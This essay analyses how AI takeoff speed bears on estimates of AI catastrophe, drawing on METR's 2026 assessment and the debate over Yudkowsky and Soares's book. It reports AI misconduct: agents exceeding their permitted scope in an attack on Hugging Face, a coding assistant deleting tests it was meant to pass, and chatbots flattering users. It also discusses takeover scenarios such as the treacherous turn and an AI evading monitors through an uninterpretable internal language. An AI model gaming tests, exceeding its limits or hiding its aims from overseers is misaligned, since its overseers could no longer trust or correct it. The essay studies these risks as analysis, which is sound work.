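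The estimate calls for caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes models from other laboratories. METR pointed out that its index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Outsiders also can't examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

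Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that it is hard to say exactly how much. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work and had little confidence in that conclusion.

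Progress looks slower in data from other companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. He argues that tests a computer can mark favour tidy problems, while real work is messier, even in computer science.

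Mowshowitz reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same scenario. He judged that a doubled pace of research put Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation led to full self-improvement in less than a year. Naam measured how long a real task AI can finish, while Mowshowitz measured how fast a company's models improve on benchmarks. Naam also used hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less of the kind he needed. Both could be right if AI that still fails at long, messy tasks is already very useful to the researchers who supervise it. METR's finding that Anthropic's staff use their models mainly as assistants fits this.

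Taken together, the evidence counts against the most abrupt versions of foom. Christiano predicted in 2018 that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, and an AI company that works about twice as fast with AI assistants looks like the mediocre stage. People who expected a machine to go from irrelevant to overwhelming in a weekend didn't specifically predict this stage, although their view didn't rule it out. The speedup also makes a takeoff of a year or two more likely, because the feedback loop now seems to be running. OpenAI's figures and the poor results on tasks that require judgement are evidence for a longer takeoff or a stall.

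AI progress so far has not passed Christiano's output test. A participant in a later discussion of his forecast pointed out that AI has had no discernible effect on world output. The participant concluded that a takeoff in Christiano's sense had not started, so people had had little chance to learn how fast it would be.

### If progress speeds up

People who lowered their catastrophe estimates because progress was gradual have to raise them again if it accelerates. Suppose gradual progress had persuaded Anna to cut her credence in a fast takeoff to 40 percent, which put her catastrophe estimate at 66 percent. AI research then accelerates in a way that she thinks is twice as likely if a fast takeoff is coming than if it isn't. Her odds of a fast takeoff rise from 2:3 to 4:3, a credence of 57 percent, and her catastrophe estimate rises to 73 percent. She was not wrong to lower it earlier, since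 she had different evidence then.

Her estimate might rise even if the acceleration did not make a weekend takeoff any more likely. Her 50 percent chance of catastrophe in a gradual takeoff was an average over takeoffs of different lengths. Suppose she thinks a two-year takeoff has a 70 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a ten-year takeoff has a 40 percent chance, and that she first thought the longer one twice as likely. The average is then 50 percent. If the news from Anthropic makes the shorter one twice as likely instead, the average becomes 60 percent. After her five quiet years, when she gives a fast takeoff a 70 percent probability, this raises her overall estimate from 78 percent to 81 percent, which removes nearly all the reassurance of those years without any sudden jump.

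The same rule applies to the other side. If Byrnes is right that language models have almost no bearing on when or how fast superintelligence arrives, then an acceleration in language models shouldn't raise his credence in a fast takeoff any more than their gradual progress lowered it, though it could worry him for other reasons. But someone who dismissed a decade of gradual progress as irrelevant to takeoff speed, and then took METR's findings as confirming a fast takeoff, would be counting the same kind of evidence only when it suited them.

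How much this evidence should change someone's view also depends on what they already expected. Mowshowitz made only minor updates after METR's assessment, because he had made the major ones before. He was surprised that so many others were surprised, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. He thought that people who now updated a great deal were probably right to do so, and that their earlier estimates had been mistaken. But a large update doesn't always mean the earlier estimate was mistaken. Someone who reasonably gave a doubled pace of research a 20 percent chance should update a great deal if it happens, but that one surprise is only weak evidence that 20 percent was the wrong figure.

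## What it means for takeoff speed to be load-bearing

Evidence about takeoff speed can move someone's catastrophe estimate only if they think one speed is more dangerous than another. Anna's estimate could fall by 32 points because she thought a fast takeoff was 40 points more dangerous than a gradual one. People who say their worry never depended on speed are claiming that this gap is zero, or close to it, for them.

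A premise is load-bearing if removing it would change the conclusion or the confidence that people place in it. With C for catastrophe, F for a fast takeoff and G for a gradual one, the load that speed carries in a person's thinking is:

load = P(C|F) − P(C|G)

If the two estimates are equal, the load is zero and the person should not update, however much the pace of AI surprised them. If the estimates are 97 percent for a fast takeoff and 95 percent for a gradual one, the load is 2 points. Someone with those estimates who is 80 percent confident of a fast takeoff starts at 96.6 percent. On learning that takeoff is gradual, they should drop to 95 percent, a change of 1.6 points that is too small for anyone else to notice.

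The load doesn't depend on how likely the person thought a fast takeoff was. Ben gave it only 10 percent, so his estimate fell by 4 points, but his load was 40 points, the same as Anna's. A person's estimate can even stay the same when the load is large. Clara thought a fast takeoff was 30 points more dangerous than a gradual one, but if she had given a stall 20 percent, learning that takeoff is gradual would hardly have changed her estimate.

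Measuring load in percentage points also hides changes among people who are nearly certain. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 99.9 percent after a fast takeoff and 99 percent after a gradual one. The load is only 0.9 points, but survival is ten times as likely if takeoff is gradual. If this person was 80 percent confident of a fast takeoff and then learns that it is gradual, their credence in survival should rise from 0.28 to 1 percent. Their probability of catastrophe hardly changes, but the difference might matter a lot to someone deciding whether to pursue a career in AI safety research.

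### Carrying the conclusion and carrying the confidence

An argument for catastrophe usually needs several things to be true at once. One of them is often that humanity will face a critical try, meaning the first time humans must align an AI that could take control if they failed. Suppose someone thinks a single critical try is 95 percent likely if takeoff is fast and 60 percent likely if it is gradual. The argument's other premises, such as that developers would fail the try, hold together with probability 0.9 in both cases. Then:

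fast: 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

gradual: 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54

Takeoff speed accounts for about 32 points here, the difference between an 86 percent chance of catastrophe and a 54 percent chance. But 54 percent is still appalling, and anyone who thought AI companies should stop when the chance was 86 percent would almost certainly still think so. Speed is therefore load-bearing for near-certainty about catastrophe, but not for the conclusion that AI companies should stop.

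Whether takeoff speed is load-bearing depends on the conclusion. If takeoff is slower than expected, someone who would support a worldwide halt to AI development at a 10 percent risk still has a reason to support it, but someone who thinks a halt would do so much harm that only an 80 percent risk could justify it no longer does.

The multiplication assumes that catastrophe can't happen without a critical try, which is too simple. People might hand over control little by little to a large number of AI systems, none of which ever seizes anything. Let r be the probability of catastrophe if there is no critical try. The load then becomes:

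load = (0.95 − 0.60) × (0.9 − r)

If r is 0.3, the two estimates are 87 and 66 percent, and the load falls to 21 points. If r is 0.9, both estimates are 90 percent and the load is zero. So a person who claims that speed makes no difference must show either that speed has no effect on whether a critical try happens or how it goes, or that the slower routes to disaster are about as deadly as the sudden one. Showing that a smooth takeoff could also end badly is not enough, because it establishes only that r is above zero, and the second claim requires an r of about 0.9.

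### From *Superintelligence* to later arguments

In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, who had been working on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, published an analysis of how the arguments about AI risk had changed. In his reading of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom traced the danger to the alignment problem, assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive through a discontinuous jump in one system's abilities, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

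Adamczewski thought that three steps of Bostrom's argument needed the jump. The first was that a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, which is hard to imagine if its rivals are always just behind. The second was that nobody could solve alignment by trial and error. The third was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. If abilities grow gradually, people should presumably see some weaker AIs try to deceive them and fail.

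The treacherous turn seems to depend on the jump less than the other two steps do. Weaker AIs will fail at deception only if they attempt it, and in 2021 Yudkowsky thought they would wait until they could hide everything.

Later writers dropped the assumption of a discontinuity. Adamczewski names Christiano and Katja Grace, who still saw misalignment as the source of danger but argued that human values could lose influence even in a gradual takeoff, if people deployed advanced AI throughout the economy before solving alignment. In their version, it is enough for AIs in general to be far ahead of humans and have different goals; no single AI has to be far ahead of the others. Adamczewski was unsure whether they would call the result an existential risk. Other people worried about misuse of AI, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. These dangers don't require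 a discontinuity either, but he thought they were rarely existential in scale. He also found nearly all the newer arguments less detailed than the older ones.

An obvious objection to the gradual version is that people might fix misaligned systems while they are still weak. A reader of Adamczewski's analysis wasn't satisfied with this objection, because a fault can be easy to see but hard to repair, and people may keep using a faulty system if it is aligned enough to be useful. The reader still expected humanity to cope, but admitted that this was mostly faith in people, since nobody had worked out in detail how the fix would happen.

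The shift from sudden-takeoff arguments to gradual ones was not clean. Another reader pointed out that early writers also worried about whether an AI's values would stay stable as it modified itself, which has nothing to do with sudden growth, while the newer worry about arms races makes most sense if the racers expect a sudden lead. Still, someone who took a high estimate from *Superintelligence* in 2014 and now defends the same figure with the argument about fading human values has changed their reasons for it. They are consistent only if they find the second argument about as strong as the first, or if they partly believed both from the beginning.

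### Collier's review

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die, so governments should stop anyone from trying. The book set off the most direct debate so far about how much their case depends on takeoff speed.

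Clara Collier, who also worries seriously about superintelligent AI, reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible*. She thought its biggest weakness was that its authors are "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning the credences they held before new evidence came in. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined hand-coded programs and doubted that neural networks had much potential, a doubt he has since called a mistake. Today's systems differ from the ones he imagined in their design, their training and what makes them improve, yet he draws the same conclusions. She also criticized his old forecast about the village idiot and Einstein, pointing out that AI had improved at a fairly predictable rate as companies scaled it up.

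Part of Collier's charge is about which premises are load-bearing. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that engineers grow modern AI by training it instead of crafting it line by line, so nobody can write good values into it. But Collier says that Yudkowsky already expected strange and uncontrollable values in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI by hand. If crafted AI and grown AI are equally deadly, learning that AI is grown is no reason for more alarm.

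Her main example was fast takeoff. She called it a key part of MIRI's earlier case and was astonished that the book gives it two sentences in the introduction and doesn't defend it. She thought the book's argument for near-certain extinction still depended on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will get only one shot at aligning superintelligence and will fail because it can't learn from its mistakes. Collier replied that people can learn from the AI they already have, unless superintelligence will be so different that studying today's systems is useless, which would take a sharp break in progress. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she thought humanity would have more than one shot.

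Collier reports that Yudkowsky, who had seen an earlier version of the review, told her he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. She disagreed, and said that without some radical discontinuity it was very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

### Harms's defence

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier on LessWrong in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He quotes a version of her review in which she called an intelligence explosion load-bearing for everything that follows in the book, and says that one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing that the explosion isn't load-bearing.

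He checked this against a list of the book's main claims by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. According to the list, superintelligence is possible and will eventually come. AI minds are alien, and nobody understands them well enough to give them reliable human values. Training an AI to be generally competent will give it goals of its own, which training it to be nice won't remove. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the AI will seek it. Humanity gets one chance to set the AI's values correctly. Extinction is therefore nearly certain.

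Harms judged the claims up to and including power-seeking to be independent of takeoff speed. He considered the objection that people might learn to align AI in the extra time a slow takeoff gives them, but answered that AI minds would still be alien and opaque. Only the claim about having a single chance seemed to him really open to dispute.

He also thought Collier had tied together things that can occur separately. Several AIs could take off in parallel, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that thousands of superhuman AIs might wait for the right day to act together. Continuous progress need not be slow, as *AI 2027* illustrates. Even the AI in the book's story hardly improves itself until it has control of the planet. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that the danger doesn't require a foom.

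Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Humanity already has spacecraft and knows a lot that would help, but it gets only one attempt because failure kills everyone. This would be true even if the asteroid were entirely familiar. So a person can believe that humanity gets only one chance with superintelligence without believing that today's research is useless. Harms thought Yudkowsky's actual view was that such research is insufficient.

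Harms then tried to state the best case for Collier's side. Developers would fail many times with weak AI, learn from it, and be ready for dangerous AI, much as a video game player practises on easy enemies before facing the hardest one. Harms saw some truth in this, but he called these failures practice at an easier, related task, which doesn't give anyone a second attempt at the real one.

The asteroid comparison shows that research can be useful even if we have only one chance, but not that the single attempt will fail. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on its first try, after earlier missions had rehearsed most of the flight. The chance that a single attempt succeeds depends on how much practice came before it and how closely that practice resembled the real thing, and takeoff speed affects both.

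Harms wrote that a long, slow period with AI that is not yet extremely dangerous would be a benefit, provided it didn't lull people into complacency, and that studying such AI could plausibly make people better at alignment. If he believes that, he should think catastrophe less likely in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one. He said that catastrophe is still the most likely outcome when progress is slow, which is compatible with a probability of 55 percent or of 95 percent. His defence establishes that his conclusion doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but he gives no figure for how much his confidence does.

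His sorting of the premises is also too generous in one place. Nobody *now* understands AI well enough to give it human values, whatever the speed of takeoff. But a catastrophe estimate needs a premise about what people will understand when somebody builds superintelligence, and that could well depend on how many years they spend working with nearly superhuman systems first.

### Collier's restated claim

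In the comments under Harms's post, Collier agreed that her wording had been inaccurate. She said she had written several drafts distinguishing foom, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, and had chosen the most extreme wording. She still made the narrower claim that the book's case needs a pretty radical discontinuity between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. She stressed that Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that nothing anyone plans to do can work. If they had claimed only an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies, she would have agreed. Without a discontinuity, she found their case "maybe plausible" but couldn't see the argument that it was certain.

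She also questioned whether misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Whether an AI can take over depends on the world as well as on the AI, so no particular level of intelligence guarantees success. She expected a wide range of ability in which AIs would beat human experts but couldn't overpower humanity single-handedly. She thought much would depend on how people, including those working with other AIs, responded in that period. Biologists she had spoken to doubted that an AI could do the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios without many slow real-world experiments.

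The argument then moved to the story in the middle of the book, in which a company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. By morning Sable has a way round the safeguards and a plan to escape. Collier described this as an AI that wakes up with a completely novel ability and desire. One commenter disputed nearly every detail. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI models were already thinking about avoiding retraining in 2024. Engineers, not Sable, introduced its habit of reasoning in lists of numbers instead of English. The story relies on three technical advances, and the commenter thought real generations of models had differed by about as much. The commenter found the story a little stranger than current trends would suggest, but not magical.

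Another commenter, who also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had a good reply, conceded more, agreeing that the Sable story includes a sudden jump of the kind Collier meant. During the night, Sable's concepts drift until its thoughts amount to a new language, which makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring tools at the same moment. The commenter added that an update could just as easily have scrambled Sable's reasoning without making it smarter, and the tools would still have failed.

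Safeguards can fail during smooth progress, without any jump in capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting around this by asking in Portuguese. The training hadn't carried over to Portuguese, which the models already knew. But the failure was minor, and companies could see it and work on it, which is the kind of learning Collier was counting on.

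More fundamentally, Collier objected to the book's contrast between an AI's "deep capabilities" and the "shallow tricks" that hold it back, which the capabilities inevitably overcome. She said that calling one "deep" and the other "shallow" assumed the conclusion. The commenter who had defended the details agreed that, according to the book, safeguards fail above some level of intelligence, and thought the arguments for this were strong.

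Most of this disagreement arises because people use "discontinuity" to mean both a jump in ability and a threshold in consequences. A river can rise by a centimetre an hour and still flood a town once it reaches a certain height. Similarly, AI could improve smoothly and still pass a point beyond which a misaligned system would win. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on that threshold, and they are right that smooth progress doesn't remove it.

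Smooth progress does change what people know when they reach the point where an AI could take control. The last AI too weak to do so would be almost as capable as the first one strong enough, so developers should learn a lot about the stronger system by testing the weaker one, unless something else changes at that threshold. Harms suggested that the AI's behavior might change. An AI that can't win gains nothing from scheming, so the first dangerous AI might also be the first that seriously schemes. He called this a hard call and said it wasn't load-bearing for whether humanity gets one chance. But it matters a lot for whether humanity wastes that chance.

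Kraus (2025) makes the same point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, and they compare relying on such tests to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus thought they had not clearly explained why the difference would be so sharp. He guessed that they expect machine intelligence to leap ahead after some threshold, as human intelligence did beyond the chimpanzee's. Without a leap, he argued, using each generation of AI to help align the next could keep working.

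### Whether there has to be a critical try

Another commenter on Harms's post went further than Collier and denied that gradual progress leads to a critical try at all. The commenter accepted that a foom would make any mistake in an AI's values permanent, but argued that without one, AI systems would take over a growing share of the world's work and power over many years, and no single release would decide the outcome. Developers could release an imperfect system, see what goes wrong and correct the next one, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, was openly hostile in 2023.

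The commenter compared this to genetic engineering. If people kept improving their children's genes, the enhanced humans would eventually surpass everyone else in every way, and nobody could name the day someone created "the superhuman". They might well become able to seize power by force, but the commenter thought it more likely that they would come to run companies and governments through ordinary careers.

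A reply in the same thread explained that Yudkowsky and Soares claim there is one chance to align the first system whose failure would cost humanity control, rather than the first human-level AI or even the first superintelligence as such. An opponent can deny that such a system will ever exist, because checks on AI will grow along with its abilities and people will be able to contain every failure. Or the opponent can accept that it will exist but argue that humanity will be much better prepared by then, because earlier AIs will have done much of the research. The genetic-engineering commenter had given the first answer, which the reply accepted as a fair rejection of the premise.

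Others thought this answer understated the risk in the gradual world. They argued that humanity could pass the point of no return long before any AI seized power, because companies, investors and governments would depend on AI and no single event would prompt them to stop. One reader argued that being able to correct one system doesn't help much if less careful developers can outcompete it with uncorrected systems. These are arguments for a high r. Another objection, close to Byrnes's view, was that years of smooth progress with language models might still end in the sudden discovery of a brain-like algorithm. That would be a fast takeoff, so this objection affects P(F) but not the load.

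A small calculation shows what the commenters were disagreeing about. Suppose developers have only one try, with an AI that is 90 percent likely to be misaligned and certain to win if it is. Now suppose a weaker system comes first. It is also 90 percent likely to be misaligned, and if it is, it tries to take control and succeeds half the time. Out of 100 futures, 45 end in catastrophe at this stage, 45 contain a failed attempt, and in 10 the weaker system is aligned and nothing happens. If a failed attempt teaches developers enough to cut the chance that the next system is misaligned to 40 percent, 18 of the 45 futures with a failed attempt end in catastrophe later. So do 9 of the 10 in which nothing happened, where the chance is still 90 percent. The total is 72 catastrophes, compared with 90 when there was only one try.

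If the weaker system would have succeeded only one time in ten, the total is about 50. If failed attempts teach nothing, the total rises to about 95, which is worse than a single try because humanity runs the risk twice for no benefit. If the weaker system is cunning enough to wait until a successor is sure to win, the total is 90 again.

Extra tries make a gradual takeoff safer if misaligned AIs act before they can win, if their early attempts mostly fail, and if people learn from the failures. AIs have already misbehaved in the open, as in the attack on Hugging Face that made Robins more hopeful. That attack is some evidence that weak systems don't reliably hide, but it is weaker evidence about AIs that seek control of the world, because nobody has shown that those systems were seeking it. On learning from failures, Collier argued that companies had fixed most bad behaviour once they bothered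 to try. A MIRI employee in the thread answered that researchers still don't know why chatbots flatter their users, let alone what goes on inside them. Another commenter reported that the coding assistant Claude Code regularly deleted tests that it was supposed to pass.

One defender of the book gave what may be the fairest estimate of the gradual case. They expected humans to lose control eventually, even in a chain where people supervise AIs that supervise stronger AIs, just as human partners in chess became a hindrance to the programs they worked with. But they thought gradual control would *probably work* if its builders took seriously the engineering problems that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which resemble those of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. They complained that people mostly use gradual progress as an excuse not to face these problems. On this view, P(C|G)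 could be high or low, depending mainly on how hard people work on these problems.

### Which premises survive, and how strongly

A gradual takeoff does not weaken the claim that superintelligence is possible, and steady progress makes it more believable that someone will build it. Nor does it affect the claim that most goals make power useful, since that claim is about what an AI wants and not how fast it arrived. Collier doubted that great technical skill, long-term planning and a drive for power would all emerge together, but she would have the same doubt about a fast takeoff.

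The claim that developers won't know how to give AI the right values becomes weaker, because they have more time to learn how and better systems to study. The critical try premise still applies, but less strongly. At some point an AI will probably exist that could win if it were misaligned, but it may be one of many, the world will have had years to prepare for it, and developers may have practiced on very similar systems. Suppose these changes lower the probability of the critical try premise from 0.95 to 0.6, as in the example above, and that of the other premises together from 0.9 to 0.75. The probability of catastrophe by this route then falls from 86 percent to 45 percent.

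Near-certainty therefore requires a separate argument, either that the slower routes are just as deadly or that an AI would hide its aims so well that practice is worthless. MIRI's side came close to granting this. Harms had noted that he and some colleagues are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Someone, apparently Harms, replied to Collier's comment and agreed that the book gives no argument that building superintelligence is certain to kill everyone. He added that it may be easy to predict that a misaligned superintelligence would win, but nobody can know exactly how good alignment science will be when someone first builds one. Another commenter was more confident, and thought it moderately easy to predict that capabilities research will outrun safety research. That would hold in a gradual takeoff too, so it is the sort of claim that could keep P(C|G) high.

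Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sided with Harms and thought Collier was attacking a claim the book doesn't make, because the book "very explicitly does not depend on the foom". He also said that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident. Both judgements can be right, if the first is about what the argument depends on and the second is about how confident they should be in its conclusion. He responded similarly to another critic, Gary Marcus, who thought a superintelligence might defeat humanity but wouldn't inevitably do so. Mowshowitz disagreed, but replied that a large chance of defeat was already enough reason not to build it.

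That reply works against someone who wants to build superintelligence, but it cannot justify the book's level of confidence. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum under *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant argued that nobody could be more than 90 percent sure of everything that has to go right, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance that a race to superintelligence ruins the world. Someone replied that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't arguing for a 10 percent chance of ruin. The respondent knew of nobody who put the risk at 10 percent and also thought that only a global moratorium could reduce it. If that is so, the case for a moratorium also depends partly on the book's confidence. At 54 percent the case for drastic action is still strong, but it becomes worth asking whether something less than a worldwide halt would reduce the risk, a question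 Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need to ask at 95 percent.

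## Estimates that did not move: which reasons hold up

People whose estimates of catastrophe risk did not change while AI improved gradually may say that speed never affected their estimate, that they expected gradual progress, or that they updated years ago. They may also say that other news offset the update, that they found better reasons for the same estimate, or that the figure was never a worked-out probability. Any of these can be true, and other people can check each one, mostly against the person's earlier statements.

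### "Speed never mattered"

This defence requires a load close to zero, meaning that the person thinks a gradual takeoff is about as deadly as a fast one. Someone who says so only now, when a large load would require them to change their mind, has a motive to remember having always thought so. A statement made before the evidence came in is much more convincing.

One such statement is a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff*, in which a reader argued that people would be unable to react even to a six-month takeoff, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was able to take control very suddenly. Someone who believed this had no reason to feel safer on learning that takeoff would last six months instead of a day. But they might still have thought that ten years would be long enough to catch the AI. An earlier statement like this therefore justifies an unchanged estimate only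 for the takeoff speeds it covers.

Someone can also say for years that a slow takeoff could end badly while believing that a fast one would be worse. How they argue gives some clue to whether they believe this. In the comments under *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from MIRI, a critic imagined someone who fears an invasion of the United States, doesn't know which coast the enemy will choose, and wants a larger army in either case. Announcing that the enemy will land on the East Coast would still be misleading, because it makes the claim harder for others to assess. Similarly, people who think takeoff speed makes no difference should be able to describe the danger without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If they never do, others can reasonably doubt that their estimates don't depend on speed.

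### "I expected gradual progress"

Someone who gave a gradual takeoff a 90 percent chance has little reason to update when one occurs. Ben's estimate fell by only 4 points, a change few people would notice in a figure he gives from memory. This defence is easy to check if the person's earlier forecasts are on record.

If someone put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent and the chance of a gradual takeoff at 90 percent, their estimate of catastrophe given a gradual takeoff must have been about 89 percent or more, even if they considered catastrophe certain in a fast one. So they needed a strong argument for catastrophe in a gradual takeoff from the beginning. If all their arguments were about sudden jumps, they probably did not expect gradual progress as confidently as they now remember.

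Other people mean that they expected gradual progress before a sudden takeoff. As with Byrnes's view of AI revenue, this only delays the update, so they should say at what point further smooth progress would begin to count against their view. Byrnes did this by predicting that language models would never build a billion-dollar company without human help. Unless they name such a point, their defence would fit any course of events short of a completed takeoff.

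### "I updated years ago"

Arguments can change a credence before any evidence arrives. Suppose Anna read Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff in 2018 and cut her credence in a fast one from 80 to 20 percent. Her catastrophe estimate should have fallen at once from 82 to 58 percent. When she later learns that takeoff is gradual, her estimate should fall to 50 percent. The total drop is the same 32 points, but 24 of them came from the argument.

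The defence "I updated years ago" holds if the person's estimate of catastrophe fell when they changed their mind about speed. Ben Garfinkel reported in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that many people in the field no longer found the arguments for a sudden takeoff compelling. Those whose estimates stayed the same when they changed their minds still have to explain why. People who first formed an estimate after accepting Christiano's argument had no earlier figure to lower.

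### "Other news cancelled it"

Suppose someone puts the odds of catastrophe at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. They think gradual progress is half as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so when they see it they lower their odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Then they get bad news that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, which brings their odds back to 4 to 1. Their estimate is the same as before, even though they updated correctly both times.

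It takes some luck for the two changes to match. If the bad news had multiplied the odds by 1.5, this person would have ended at 75 percent, and if it had multiplied them by 3, at 86. For the result to round to 80 percent, to the nearest five points, the news must multiply the odds by between about 1.7 and 2.4. This can happen once, but if it happens to the same person year after year, they may be collecting bad news until the total comes out right. They should state the direction and rough size of each item separately, ideally before they add them up. Someone who can list every piece of bad news but can't remember anything that reassured them has not shown that two updates cancelled.

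The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted outside their permitted scope, are an obvious candidate for the bad news. One of them, the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, had made Robins more hopeful. It bears on the risk of catastrophe in at least three ways. The agents did something nobody had authorised, so developers can't yet reliably keep capable AI within limits, which should raise the estimate. But people noticed the attack and survived it, which should lower the estimate, because developers can learn from weak systems that fail visibly. Laboratories and officials also began to react, which should lower it a little more if the reaction lasts.

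Suppose someone at 67 percent multiplies their odds by 1.5 for the unauthorised behaviour, 0.8 for its visibility and 0.9 for the reaction. The product is 1.08, which raises their estimate to 68 percent. Counting only the unauthorised behaviour would have raised it to 75 percent. Someone who thinks the reaction was weak can reasonably leave out the last factor, but hardly anyone could get back to 80 percent this way without ignoring the good news altogether.

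How much the incidents matter also depends on whether a person expected them. Anna's 50 percent for a gradual takeoff was an average that already included futures with misbehaving agents. Suppose she thought such incidents 95 percent likely in the gradual futures that end in catastrophe and 80 percent likely in those that don't. Seeing them would raise her estimate only to 54 percent. To bring her back to 82 percent, the incidents would have to be about 4.6 times as likely in the futures that end in catastrophe as in those that don't, for example 95 percent against 21. By conservation of expected evidence, the absence of such incidents would then have lowered her estimate to about 6 percent. If she would not have lowered it that far, she cannot consistently raise it to 82 percent because of the incidents.

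The race between laboratories is also a reason to expect danger, because a company that fears its rivals has less time to study a system before building the next one. But anyone who already included the race in their estimate has little reason to raise it whenever a headline reports that the race continues. Yudkowsky, for example, assumed in 2021 that if one developer held back, somebody else would go ahead. The race is bad news for someone who had expected companies or governments to cooperate. The public calls for a slowdown in 2026 are weak evidence in the other direction, since calling for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down.

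A person can also count the race twice. A gradual takeoff is reassuring mainly because it gives people time. If competition prevents them from using that time, a gradual takeoff is less reassuring than it seemed, and the person should raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe given a gradual takeoff. That higher estimate already includes the effect of the race, so treating the race as separate bad news counts it again.

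### "I have better reasons now"

Many people who once argued from a sudden jump in AI capabilities now argue from other premises. This can be honest, since people sometimes reach a true conclusion by a bad argument and find a good one later. But someone who wants to keep an estimate will go on looking for support until they find some, so finding it is weak evidence that the estimate is right. Demski's advice about clever advocates also applies to one's own reasoning, and the test is whether the new case is better than one would expect from a motivated search.

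One way to test a new reason is to imagine hearing it while the old one still stood. Suppose someone at 80 percent lost their old reason, dropped to 50, and then found a new one that took them back to 80. The new reason moved their odds from 1:1 to 4:1, multiplying them by 4. Had they heard it before losing the old one, it should have moved them from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94 percent. If they think of the two reasons as separate ways for things to go wrong, rather than separate pieces of evidence, the figure is 92 percent. If they suspect they would have stayed at 80, the new reason isn't strong enough to replace the old one.

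The failure of one premise may also cast doubt on others, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky in 2021. Yudkowsky had once put recursive self-improvement at the centre of his forecasts, but deep learning had produced powerful abilities without it. They discussed whether this was a reason to doubt another of his ideas, which they called consequentialism, roughly the idea that very capable AI will choose its actions for their results. Yudkowsky said the two ideas were very different and he saw little connection between them, except that both belonged to one coherent view of how thinking works.

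If so, a surprise about self-improvement does not weaken the case for consequentialism. But both ideas came from the same person's judgement about minds, and a mistake about one is at least some evidence that this judgement is unreliable. People who find a worldview convincing because its parts fit together should expect to lose some confidence in the whole when one part turns out to be wrong.

### "It was never that kind of number"

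Many catastrophe estimates are feelings quickly turned into numbers, so nobody should expect them to move by 1.6 points when the theorem implies they should. In Shapira's interview *What Dario Amodei Misses in the Adolescence*, a MIRI staff member, speaking only for himself, had to give one number on the spot for how likely it is that, a couple of decades from now, the future will hold less value than the past. He answered, "I guess I'll go on record saying seventy-five percent." Shapira said his own estimate was about fifty percent but creeping up.

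Rough estimates can hide only small changes, like Ben's 4 points but not Anna's 32. They hide more near the top of the scale, where people often give a range. Someone who says "over 90 percent" may have started at 99 percent, which is odds of 99 to 1. If gradual progress cut those odds tenfold, they would be at 91 percent and could still say "over 90 percent", even though their credence in survival had risen from 1 to 9 percent. Asking for the chance of survival instead of the chance of doom would reveal the change.

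Anyone who bases decisions on an estimate of AI catastrophe has to update it as a probability, and can't treat it as a mood in other conversations. One commenter under Garfinkel's post calculated how much the figure can matter to someone allocating money. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, the value of preventing the pandemic is discounted by less than a factor of 2. Another commenter thought hardly any decisions depended on the figure in this way, because the choice of which considerations to take seriously matters more. But people who do use a high figure to redirect money, or to argue that only a worldwide halt will do, still have to update it as a probability.

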